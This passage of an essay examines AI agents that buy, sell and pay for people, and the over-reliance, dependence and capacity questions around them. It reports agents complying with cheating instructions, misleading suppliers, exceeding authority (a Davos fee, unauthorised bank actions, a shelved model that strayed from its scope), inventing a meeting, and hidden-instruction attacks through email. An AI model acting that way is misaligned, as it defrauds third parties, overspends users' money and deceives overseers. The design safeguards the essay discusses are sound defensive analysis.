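Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in December 2025, in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Each of 69 employees received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and used their answers as instructions for their agents. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

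Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, but only one determined the actual exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees did not know which model represented them.

People with the stronger model, Opus, closed about two more deals on average than people with the weaker one, Haiku. Opus also sold the same goods for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so using Haiku cost people roughly an eighth of the price on each deal. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller.

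The people who lost money did not notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by the stronger model and 4.06 for deals by the weaker one. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what the stronger one had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred the weaker one's results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for more to begin with.

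Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, who traded with colleagues. It says that agents in the real world should need some human approval. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An approval step would have caught that mistake but would hardly have helped with the prices, since people who saw the bad deals thought they were fair.

Even a machine that serves only the widow's interests can get her a bad price if the other side has a better model, and a large company can afford a better one than she gets for free. If her machine sold her husband's old car for 5,000 pounds, a gap of an eighth would be 625 pounds, although nobody knows whether the gap stays the same for expensive goods. She would learn very little about the deal from her own satisfaction with it, and more from a published price guide or by asking a local garage what it would pay.

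### Cheating through a machine

Users can also steer their own agents into cheating other people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covers 13 studies of this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the results themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine, for example by writing explicit rules or by choosing a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

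About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, and about 75% were when they had to write rules for the machine. When they only had to choose a goal, between 12% and 16% chose honesty. Someone who writes a rule that turns every 1 into a 6 is obviously lying, but someone who asks for profit can leave the false reporting to the machine and avoid thinking about it.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models such as GPT-4o. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions called for outright cheating, the models complied far more often than the human agents did. Warnings to the models reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning forbade misreporting in that particular task and was placed with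 the user's instructions, while general appeals to behave ethically were less effective.

Newer models may refuse more often than the ones in these studies. But people would still give them vague orders, because vague orders are convenient. After a burst pipe, the widow might tell her machine to get as much as it can from the insurer. She probably doesn't want it to claim for a carpet she never owned, but her instruction doesn't rule that out, and she would be the one making the false claim. A well-designed machine would ask her what the water damaged and show her the list before sending it.

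Agents may mislead others without being told to. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* mentions that agents in Andon Labs' earlier trials misled suppliers to gain an advantage. The report is brief and second-hand, but the behavior is consistent with an agent whose instructions mention only profit.

### Agents in household accounts

Household agents already do useful work. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm in New York, lets agents search his email and sort his receipts into a spreadsheet. He told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that an agent took ten minutes to find a few subscriptions he wasn't using. He estimates the job would have taken him hours, if he had done it at all.

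An agent only has to read to do this, not pay, but reading still carries a risk. Anyone can send Franco an email containing a hidden instruction, which his agent might mistake for an order from him. The attacker doesn't need to break into an account or install anything. Lynette Owens, who teaches consumers about AI at TrendLife, told CBS News that such attacks have become more common and that criminals are getting better at hiding them.

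The weakness is hard to remove because an agent has to read other people's text to be useful, and a language model receives that text in much the same form as its user's instructions. Telling the agent not to spend more than 25 dollars is therefore weak protection, since someone may hide an instruction to ignore the limit in the text it reads. A spending cap set at the bank still applies even if someone fools the agent.

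Designers can also use separate programs for reading and paying. One would read the widow's letters and pass on only the payee, the sum and the due date, and the other would pay only the companies on her list. A fraudulent letter might still cause a wrong payment to her electricity supplier, which she could get back, but her savings could not go to a stranger. This makes the machine less flexible, because someone has to update the list when she hires a new plumber.

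Without limits on what it may agree to, an agent can also commit its user to more than the user wanted. One agent agreed to a fee of about 30,000 dollars for its user to attend Davos, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Switzerland. A spending cap might have stopped the payment, but the agent could still have agreed to the fee just by sending a message. The other side may then expect the money, and agency law determines whether the user owes it. The widow's machine therefore needs a limit on what it can agree to as well as on what it can spend.

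In October 2026 Axios reported that American banks had begun to find agents inside their customers' accounts. Some banks had found cases of agents appearing to do things customers had not specifically authorised, according to CBS News' *Banks raise concerns as consumers give AI access to financial accounts*. NDTV Profit, also citing Axios, reports that many large banks are blocking other companies' agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions. Morgan Stanley is one of them, though it did not confirm any case of an agent acting without authority.

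These reports show that banks are worried, but not how often agents go wrong. An action that a customer did not specifically authorise could be a misunderstanding, the result of a hidden instruction, or something she had allowed in general terms and forgotten. The banks may also have a commercial motive, because they profit from customers who never move their savings, and an agent could move that money to a better account. A complete block would also stop the widow's machine from watching her account for suspicious payments. Banks could instead require separate permissions for viewing and paying, and enforce a limit on payments.

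Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who founded an AI security company, gives his own agents a fair amount of freedom but monitors them with tools his company builds. He advises others to ask their agents for a plain summary of how they carried out a task. The summary may help the widow spot a misunderstanding, but it isn't proof, since agents can describe things that never happened, as Claudius did with a meeting. Her bank statement is better evidence of what the machine paid.

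Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School told CBS News that guilt often keeps people from betraying a confidence, and that an agent has no such restraint. Guilt does not restrain everyone, as the figures on theft by relatives show. But a nephew who felt guilty might hesitate before asking for the money, while an agent he had deceived would not have that reason to hesitate.

### Agents that work for the shop

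Retailers have their own shopping agents. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that Walmart's agent, Sparky, had raised customers' average basket size by almost 40% compared with that of people who browsed normally. She thinks such figures suggest that some agents may be trying to get users to spend more, and that customers may find it hard to tell whether an agent works for them or for the retailer.

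The comparison does not show that Sparky caused the difference. People with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help, and some customers may have bought things they needed and would otherwise have forgotten. Walmart could test this by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing what both groups bought, what they returned and what they said about their purchases a month later. The experiment with sponsored e-books used randomly chosen groups, and instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, so the suspicion about shopping agents is reasonable even if Sparky did not cause all of the 40% difference.

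A shop's own assistant is allowed to favour the shop, as a salesman does, and most customers understand this if the assistant is clearly labelled. The widow would find the bias harder to recognise if her companion machine consulted the shop's agent and repeated its advice in the voice it uses every morning to ask how she slept. She might then trust a sales pitch as if it were her companion's own recommendation. The machine should tell her where a suggestion came from and compare it with an offer from at least one other seller before asking for her approval.

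### What better models have improved

The table sorts these failures by cause, since a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

| Cause | Examples | Effect of better models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Tungsten cubes below cost, eggs without a stove | Fewer mistakes, partly because of better tools and procedures |
| Outside steering | Discount codes, the false vote, hidden instructions | Some improvement, but determined people still succeed |
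| Conflict of interest | An agent that favours the seller who pays its maker | None to be expected from the model alone |
| Exceeding authority | The fee for Davos, unauthorised actions in bank accounts | Unclear |

Incompetence has declined the most. Claudius lost money with one model but mostly made money with its successors, within a year and in much the same kind of shop. Luna has lost money too, but a boutique with staff and a high rent is much harder to run than a fridge. The founders of Andon Labs told KTVU that they would give Luna better models as companies release them, so its results so far may soon be out of date. Paying the widow's electricity bill is easier than running either shop, and the remaining mistakes are probably few enough for limits and refunds to handle.

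It is harder to tell how much better the newer models resist being steered. Discounts at Anthropic's shop fell sharply, but Anthropic had also improved the agent's instructions, and it admits that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. An agent will give away less if customers make fewer attempts, even if it is just as easy to persuade. A fair test would send the same requests to the old model and the new one. Resisting is harder for the widow's machine because it is supposed to be kind to her family, and it would be unpleasant to live with if it treated every request from her nephew as an attack. It can be friendly to him and still check with her privately before it records anything he says about her money.

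Conflicts of interest come from the company that makes or pays for the agent, so a more capable model may just serve that company better. It could identify customers who rarely compare prices and show the expensive tariff only to them. That would also make the bias harder for a regulator to find.

Exceeding authority is the failure that might get worse as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Reassuringly, the tests caught the problem before the public got the model. But it was one of the company's most advanced models, so greater ability evidently does not guarantee that an agent will keep to its instructions. Greater ability also lets an agent do more before anybody notices.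 An agent that struggles with forms can't get far with selling a house, but if a widow asked a very capable one only what her house might be worth, it could book estate agents and a photographer before she had decided whether to move.

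## Over-reliance and the ability to take decisions back

If a widow's companion machine books estate agents too soon, she can still cancel them. Giving the machine limited authority depends on her being able to undo its decisions. She has to be able to check what it proposes, refuse it when it is wrong, and manage without it if she must.

Over-reliance can take these abilities away in three ways. She may misplace her trust, accepting a wrong answer because the machine is usually right and checking takes effort. She may become emotionally dependent, turning to the machine for comfort and reassurance until refusing it or switching it off feels like hurting or losing somebody. She may also lose the skill or the means to manage alone, because she has forgotten how to pay a bill, or because the paper statements, the passwords and the neighbour who used to help are gone. These problems don't always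 occur together, so a woman who dislikes her machine may still be helpless without it.

### Following a robot away from the exit

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Students who had only ordinary instruments noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to catch. Others had the same instruments and a computer that usually alerted them. When the computer failed to alert them, they noticed only 59% of the events, even though their instruments still showed them.

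*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment with a robot. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, to a conference room. With some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The volunteers then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by.

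All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In the smaller tests, some volunteers followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Only mistakes during the emergency made people doubt the robot, and some still followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. If they felt safe, the result is weaker evidence of what people do when their lives are at stake. Politeness would still be a concern, since it could also lead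 the widow to approve a payment.

People do seem more likely to follow a faulty robot when they are in danger or think they are. *The Development of Overtrust* points out that in the same team's earlier virtual tests, where nothing could hurt anybody, people did not follow a faulty robot. It suggests that people under threat may be glad to shift responsibility to someone or something else. A fraudster who tells the widow that thieves are emptying her account creates this kind of pressure, so a machine misled by his story would give her bad advice when she was least likely to question it.

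Later work supports part of the 2016 result but limits how far the rest can be generalized. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, repeated an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the real building. But *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes earlier simulations in which people often followed the crowd instead of the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reviews another team's experiment, in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 study, warns against assuming that laboratory results will hold in a real emergency.

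What a robot says and does also affects whether people follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that when a simulated crowd was going another way, people were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself. A companion machine can explain itself at length, and a widow who lives alone has no one around her whose choices might lead her to question its advice.

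### Rejecting a machine that is usually right

People also make the opposite mistake of relying too little on machines. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion. They asked people to forecast outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model at work chose it less often than people who had not, even though it forecast better than they did. They apparently forgave human errors more easily than the model's. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

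These results seem to conflict with those from the smoke-filled hallway, but the situations differ. The forecasters had time, a familiar alternative (their own judgement) and money at stake. The volunteers in the hallway had an alarm ringing and a robot that might have had information about the fire. Households face both kinds of situation. The widow may go on trusting a machine whose mistakes she can't see, but if it pays the wrong plumber once, she may go back to paying all her bills herself and then forget two of them.

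Nobody can therefore measure over-reliance by counting how often she says yes. A better measure compares two rates:

discrimination = share of right proposals she approves − share of wrong proposals she approves

If she approves 99% of the right proposals and 90% of the wrong ones, the difference is 9 percentage points, and her approval protects her very little. If she approves 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the difference is 70 points. She then loses time and some savings by refusing one in five of the right proposals, but she stops 90% of the wrong ones.

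### The right advice for the wrong reasons

One way to judge an adviser is by its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. Each person first filled in a questionnaire about values, and the researchers used the answers to work out which choice and which reasons would suit that person. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For somebody who cared more about friends than achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

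| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the choice and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Shares only the choice | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself |

When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the one that shared their reasons but not their choice 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their choice 29% of the time. This preference may be healthy, because a person who wants advice may want an objection from somebody who cares about the same things. But the questionnaire recorded only what people said they would do, and some might have preferred not to consult an adviser at all.

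The result casts doubt on whether the widow can judge her machine by its reasoning. The machine could use the fact that she values family to argue for the loan, because relatives help one another, or against it, because debts spoil families. Either argument would sound like her own, but neither would help her predict whether the nephew will repay.

Park and colleagues also asked about new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or dividing a donation among charities. People turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when the task was to advise them, 27% when it was to draft a message they could edit, and 38% when it was to act for them. People with the most clear-cut values were the most likely to refuse advice and drafts. So people hesitate to hand over control, at least when a researcher explicitly gives them the choice. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to decide whether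 to follow wrong advice.

### Asking a machine what to think

In daily life, people hand over judgements to AI without being asked whether they want to. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied personal questions with no right answer and sorted them by whether the user asks the AI to settle the matter or to help her think about it. The examples here come from the widow's case.

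| Task | She hands the judgement over | She keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Is my nephew only nice to me because of money?" | "What might explain why he has started visiting?" |
| Judging | "Was I mean to refuse him?" | "How might different people see my refusal?" |
| Deciding | "Should I lend him the money?" | "What should I consider before I lend it?" |
| Writing | "Write and tell him no" | "Make my letter to him kinder" |

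The researchers recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and gave them a tool to analyse their own chat histories. The tool classified more than 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and participants shared only the resulting labels. The proportion of requests that delegated a judgement to the chatbot rose steadily. Requests to make a decision were the most common kind, but ranked only fourth in participants' own estimates. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request.

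After seeing the results, 23 of the 52 donors said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they meant to rely on it less for such judgements. One said that asking for help to work things out "never felt like an option". But 25 thought they used it about the right amount. Nobody has followed the donors to see whether they changed. They were also a narrow group, as only 139 of the 932 people who started the first survey qualified, and 52 finished.

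A person who is stuck may do better with a firm answer than with another list of considerations, so asking a machine to decide isn't always harmful. Cheng and colleagues measured how people asked, which leaves open whether they followed the answers. The worrying finding is that people didn't realize they were asking the machine to decide, because people can't take back a decision they don't know they have handed over.

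Two further studies looked for causes. In an experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they faced with a partner they believed to be either an AI or a person. They left a judgement to their partner in 20.0% of messages when they believed it was an AI, and in 11.1% when they believed it was a person. The supposed person was also a language model, playing a role, so its style may explain part of the gap. People who described AI in warmer terms were also more likely to ask it to judge, which is relevant to machines designed to be warm.

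The other study used records of 1,015 people who talked to chatbots for three weeks. One chatbot flattered its users, another contradicted them, and a balanced one did neither. Users handed over judgements in 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but with the flattering chatbot the share grew over the three weeks, and people may use a companion machine for years.

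### Depending on a companion

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for emotional dependence in what people wrote to the companion services Character.AI and Replika, using conversations that users had donated. The researchers removed those that were only role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 adults. They used earlier studies to list 14 behaviours linked to over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm, and three to five people coded each conversation.

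At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations, and an observable harm appeared in 10.5%. The most common behaviour by far was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". That is close to the product's purpose, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds. People turned to the AI for comfort, which is nearer to dependence, in 16 conversations (14%). In 13, they let it settle emotional questions, such as whether a reaction was justified. Five people wrote that they had no need to talk to others.

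A few people accounted for most of the messages the researchers marked, with about 61% coming from just five conversations. One user told her companion that she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly, which suggests she gave its advice a lot of weight. Another felt guilty for not making more time for hers. That sort of guilt could make it hard for a widow to move the electricity account from her companion to her daughter.

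Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the behaviours caused the harms. Their method can only find what people typed, so it would miss someone who quietly stopped seeing friends. It is also poor at showing change, because half of the users with dated records had histories shorter than a few hours. The people who gave the conversations were 33 years old on average, much younger than 82.

Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025 as they used ChatGPT in different ways. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. For someone with few visitors, a machine she misses when it's away may still be better than no company, but her dependence becomes a problem when the machine also holds her payment card.

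### How approval becomes a habit

An approval step weakens even if the user feels nothing for the machine. Suppose, as before, that the widow's machine gets 1% of payments wrong and asks her to approve five a month. On average, she will see one mistaken request every 20 months and should approve all the others.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among the jumbled objects in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The images were equally hard in both cases, but people who were used to finding nothing gave up sooner. Attention also drops quickly with repetition. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings, and visual processing fell sharply the second time they saw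 the same warning.

Users of AI agents behave similarly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% among very experienced users. One encouraging difference is that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise if the user can tell when something is going wrong. Programmers see errors on the screen within minutes, but the widow might not notice a bad payment for weeks.

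### Skills, passwords and neighbours

Disuse can weaken even expert skills. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workloads may have contributed to the fall.

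Some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

Nobody seems to have done a similar study of household bills. If the pattern holds, the widow will remember how to write a cheque long after she has lost track of what she pays, to whom and when, and whether 140 pounds is a normal amount for February. She needs that knowledge both to check the machine and to take over from it, so losing it makes misplaced trust worse. Relatives may also mistake her lack of practice for failing memory and conclude that she can no longer manage money.

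The people around her lose practice too. Vallor worried about their character, but there is also a practical loss if the nephew no longer knows which drawer the policies are in. Some of the means to take decisions back can disappear even if nobody forgets anything, as when the supplier has stopped sending paper bills, the machine has the only copy of a password, or login codes go to her late husband's phone.

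### When Moxie's maker closed

Moxie was a small talking robot designed to help children aged about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. Its maker, Embodied, sold it for about 800 dollars. In December 2024 the company told owners that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a planned funding round. Moxie relied on remote servers for its conversations, so the robots would soon stop talking. Most owners could not expect a refund.

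Parents had to explain the loss to children who thought of the robot as a friend, and some posted videos of their children crying. Embodied supplied a letter to help. Such losses can distress adults too. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it closed.

Former members of Embodied's staff then worked on OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run the robot from a home computer. It shows that a companion robot can keep working after its maker closes, but it suits families with someone who can set up a server. The widow would need her nephew for that, and if he runs the server, he can also read what she says to the robot.

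Moxie did not pay bills, so when it stopped working its owners lost a companion and the money they had spent on it, but they could still manage their affairs. If a machine with standing authority to pay bills stopped as suddenly, its owner might not find out until the electricity company sent a payment reminder.

### What the remedies can do

A pause can make people think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several kinds of pause, including making people wait for the AI's suggestion and making them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. People liked the most effective designs least, so a maker that competes for customers will be tempted to drop the pause.

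Cheng and colleagues found the same tension when they tried to make language models less directive. Telling a model that the user wanted to work things out for herself was enough to change its answers. But when they asked 200 people to compare answers, most preferred the directive ones, while saying that the others would better help them form their own view. For the widow, it makes sense for the machine to pause before a decision about the loan or the house. It could ask what she thinks before giving its view, but pay the electricity bill without discussion.

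Nguyen and colleagues propose matching the interruption to the behaviour. A user who keeps asking the machine to judge would get several possibilities instead of one answer, and a user who calls it her only friend would get encouragement to talk to others. This requires software that monitors intimate conversations for signs of dependence, and the company could use those signs to sell things to the user. The models tested also never recognised the two signs that matter most, compulsive return and the claim to need nobody else, though the test included only six examples of the two combined.

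Lawmakers have so far preferred limits and reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must tell users that they are talking to an AI. It must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The company must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

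China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. Under the draft, services would have had to give every user a reminder after two hours of continuous use, step in when users showed signs of dependence, and let users leave easily. Companies would also have had to help older users name an emergency contact and give notice before withdrawing a service, and they would have been barred from imitating an older user's relatives.

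The timers and reminders don't help a user who has forgotten how to pay a bill. A timer suits a teenager who talks to a character all evening, but ElliQ's users talk to it often and probably briefly, so a two-hour limit on continuous use might never apply to them. Strict rules can also cause people to lose a companion, even though the rules are meant to soften that loss. In July the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the Chinese rules approached, and anyone attached to one would have lost it.

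Regular practice might help the widow stay able to take decisions back. She could pay one bill a month without the machine's help, and go through a full statement with her nephew twice a year. This would take perhaps an hour a month and keep both of them familiar with her affairs. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by adding false images of weapons, and her machine could add an occasional false request in the same way, if she had agreed to it. If one request in six were false, mistakes would be common enough to keep her looking for them, and somebody could check how many she caught. But for a woman whose memory is slipping, false requests may be more upsetting than useful, and paying the monthly bill is the safer exercise.

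A plan for shutdown should assume that the company gives no notice, since Embodied's customers got very little. The machine should produce a new printed list of payees and due dates every quarter, so that she has a recent one if the company fails. She should hold the passwords herself, with a copy in a sealed envelope. Where possible, the machine should set up direct debits at her bank instead of making each payment itself, because the bank will keep paying the electricity company after the machine stops. After telling her nephew, she could switch the machine off for a week each year to see which bills go unpaid and how much she misses it.

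## Decisions for people who are losing the ability to decide

Paying one bill a month by hand may keep the widow in practice, but it won't stop her memory from failing. According to Respess and colleagues, nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking greater than age alone would explain. Many can still run a household with some help. If their condition gets worse, a machine that reads the post and tracks due dates becomes more useful, but they become less able to notice its mistakes.

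### Judging capacity one decision at a time

In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate her choice. Failing at any one of these is enough. But others must assume that she has capacity until somebody shows that she probably doesn't, and they must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. They also can't conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her choice is unwise.

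The widow has to remember the information only long enough to decide. If she agrees on Monday to change her energy supplier and has forgotten the conversation by Friday, she may still have had capacity on Monday. How much she has to understand depends on the decision. To pay the electricity bill, she needs to know roughly who is asking for money and why, but to sell the house, she needs to understand where she would live afterwards, what it would cost, what else she could do, and that she couldn't come back.

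A companion machine that talks to someone every day could tell an assessor that they are clearest before lunch, or that they have started asking the same question five times a day. A person still has to talk to them, because the change might come from an infection or a flat hearing-aid battery.

### Supporting a decision and substituting one

In supported decision-making, other people help a person understand her options and express a choice, but she makes the decision herself. In substitute decision-making, someone else makes it for her. A machine is supporting her if it reads the care home's contract aloud in short sentences and repeats the cost when she asks. If it signs the contract because it has calculated that she would be safer there, it has made a substitute decision. Support can gradually turn into substitution, for example if the machine stops mentioning home care because the subject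 upsets her.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, made this distinction part of international law. It gives disabled people the same legal capacity as others, including the right to control their own finances, and requires states to provide the support they may need to exercise that capacity. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and protect against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

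Whether the article permits any substitute decisions is disputed. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that it permits none. The committee said that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away a person's legal capacity, and that states should replace substitute decision-making with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests. Canada and Australia had accepted the convention on the understanding that it still allows some substitute decisions. In 2015 Freeman and colleagues warned in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's reading could harm the people it was meant to protect, for instance by depriving them of treatment.

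Critics can fairly say that whoever interprets the will of a silent patient is making the decision, whatever the committee calls it. The two readings differ more for a person who speaks clearly but can't weigh the consequences. Suppose the widow insists on staying at home but no longer understands that she keeps leaving the gas on. English law lets somebody consider her wishes and then override them in her best interests. The committee would have others start from her wish to stay and look for ways to make that safer, perhaps by replacing the gas cooker. That is a good starting point even for someone who thinks the committee goes too far.

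On either reading, a machine whose maker earns commission from care homes is a poor supporter. People with dementia also have little say in how such machines work. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, found that designers tend to see cognitive problems as an obstacle to involving people with dementia, although researchers are testing the use of facilitators to help them take part. Deusdad also notes that people with dementia often face stigma before they have severe symptoms. A family might therefore conclude too early that the widow can't decide.

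### A robot that weighs duties

A machine that supports someone needs a rule for what to do when she refuses. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed one for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. As Anderson and Anderson (2010) explain in *Robot Be Good*, they programmed it into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find a patient, bring the medicine and email a doctor or other overseer. Their method has five steps:

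1. The designers list the robot's duties, which here are to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each duty is binding unless another overrides it.
2. They score each possible action on each duty, with a positive number if it fulfils the duty and a negative one if it violates it.
3. They collect cases in which ethicists agree on the right action, and subtract the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.
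4. A learning program searches for a principle that fits all the cases. It starts with a rule so loose that it approves every action, and tightens the rule until it rejects all the wrong ones.
5. The robot scores the actions open to it, applies the principle and takes the best one. It repeats this as circumstances change.

If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists judge them differently, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to reconsider a judgement, name a duty they had overlooked or use a finer scale.

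Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, work through the case of a patient who refuses medicine. If the robot tells nobody, it fails to prevent some harm (−1) but respects the patient's autonomy (+1). If it notifies the overseer, the scores are reversed. In this case the ethicists think preventing harm matters more, so the program subtracts the scores for silence from those for notifying:

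(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying is two points better at preventing harm and two points worse for autonomy. From this and other cases, the program learned to prefer notifying if at least one of these conditions holds, where each difference is the score for notifying minus the score for silence:

- harm difference ≥ 1
- benefit difference ≥ 3
- harm difference ≥ −1, benefit difference ≥ −3 and autonomy difference ≥ −1

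The first row of the table is their case, assuming the actions have the same benefit. The scores in the other rows are invented.

| What the patient misses by refusing | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine that prevents harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notifies |
| A medicine that does a little good | 0 | 2 | −2 | Does not notify |
| A medicine that does a lot of good | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notifies |

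In the first row, the difference in harm alone determines the decision. The principle doesn't add up the scores, so the robot would notify however strongly the patient objected.

The scores also change with time. The overseer enters when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do, how long that harm would take to develop, and the same details for the benefit. Anderson and Anderson imagine a care home resident who is busy talking and tells the robot he will take his tablet later. The robot accepts and carries on with its rounds. Later it reminds him again, because a doctor has said that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the tablet. He ignores it, so the robot explains the problem, waits for an answer, and then tells a nurse. It never forces him to take the tablet, so it uses much milder power than robots that restrain people.

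### Who chose the cases

The principle depends on ethicists' judgements, so it matters who they were and what they considered. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the program's principles by giving five ethicists 28 questions about medicine reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (about 88%). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (about 85%). This is still a good result, but 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

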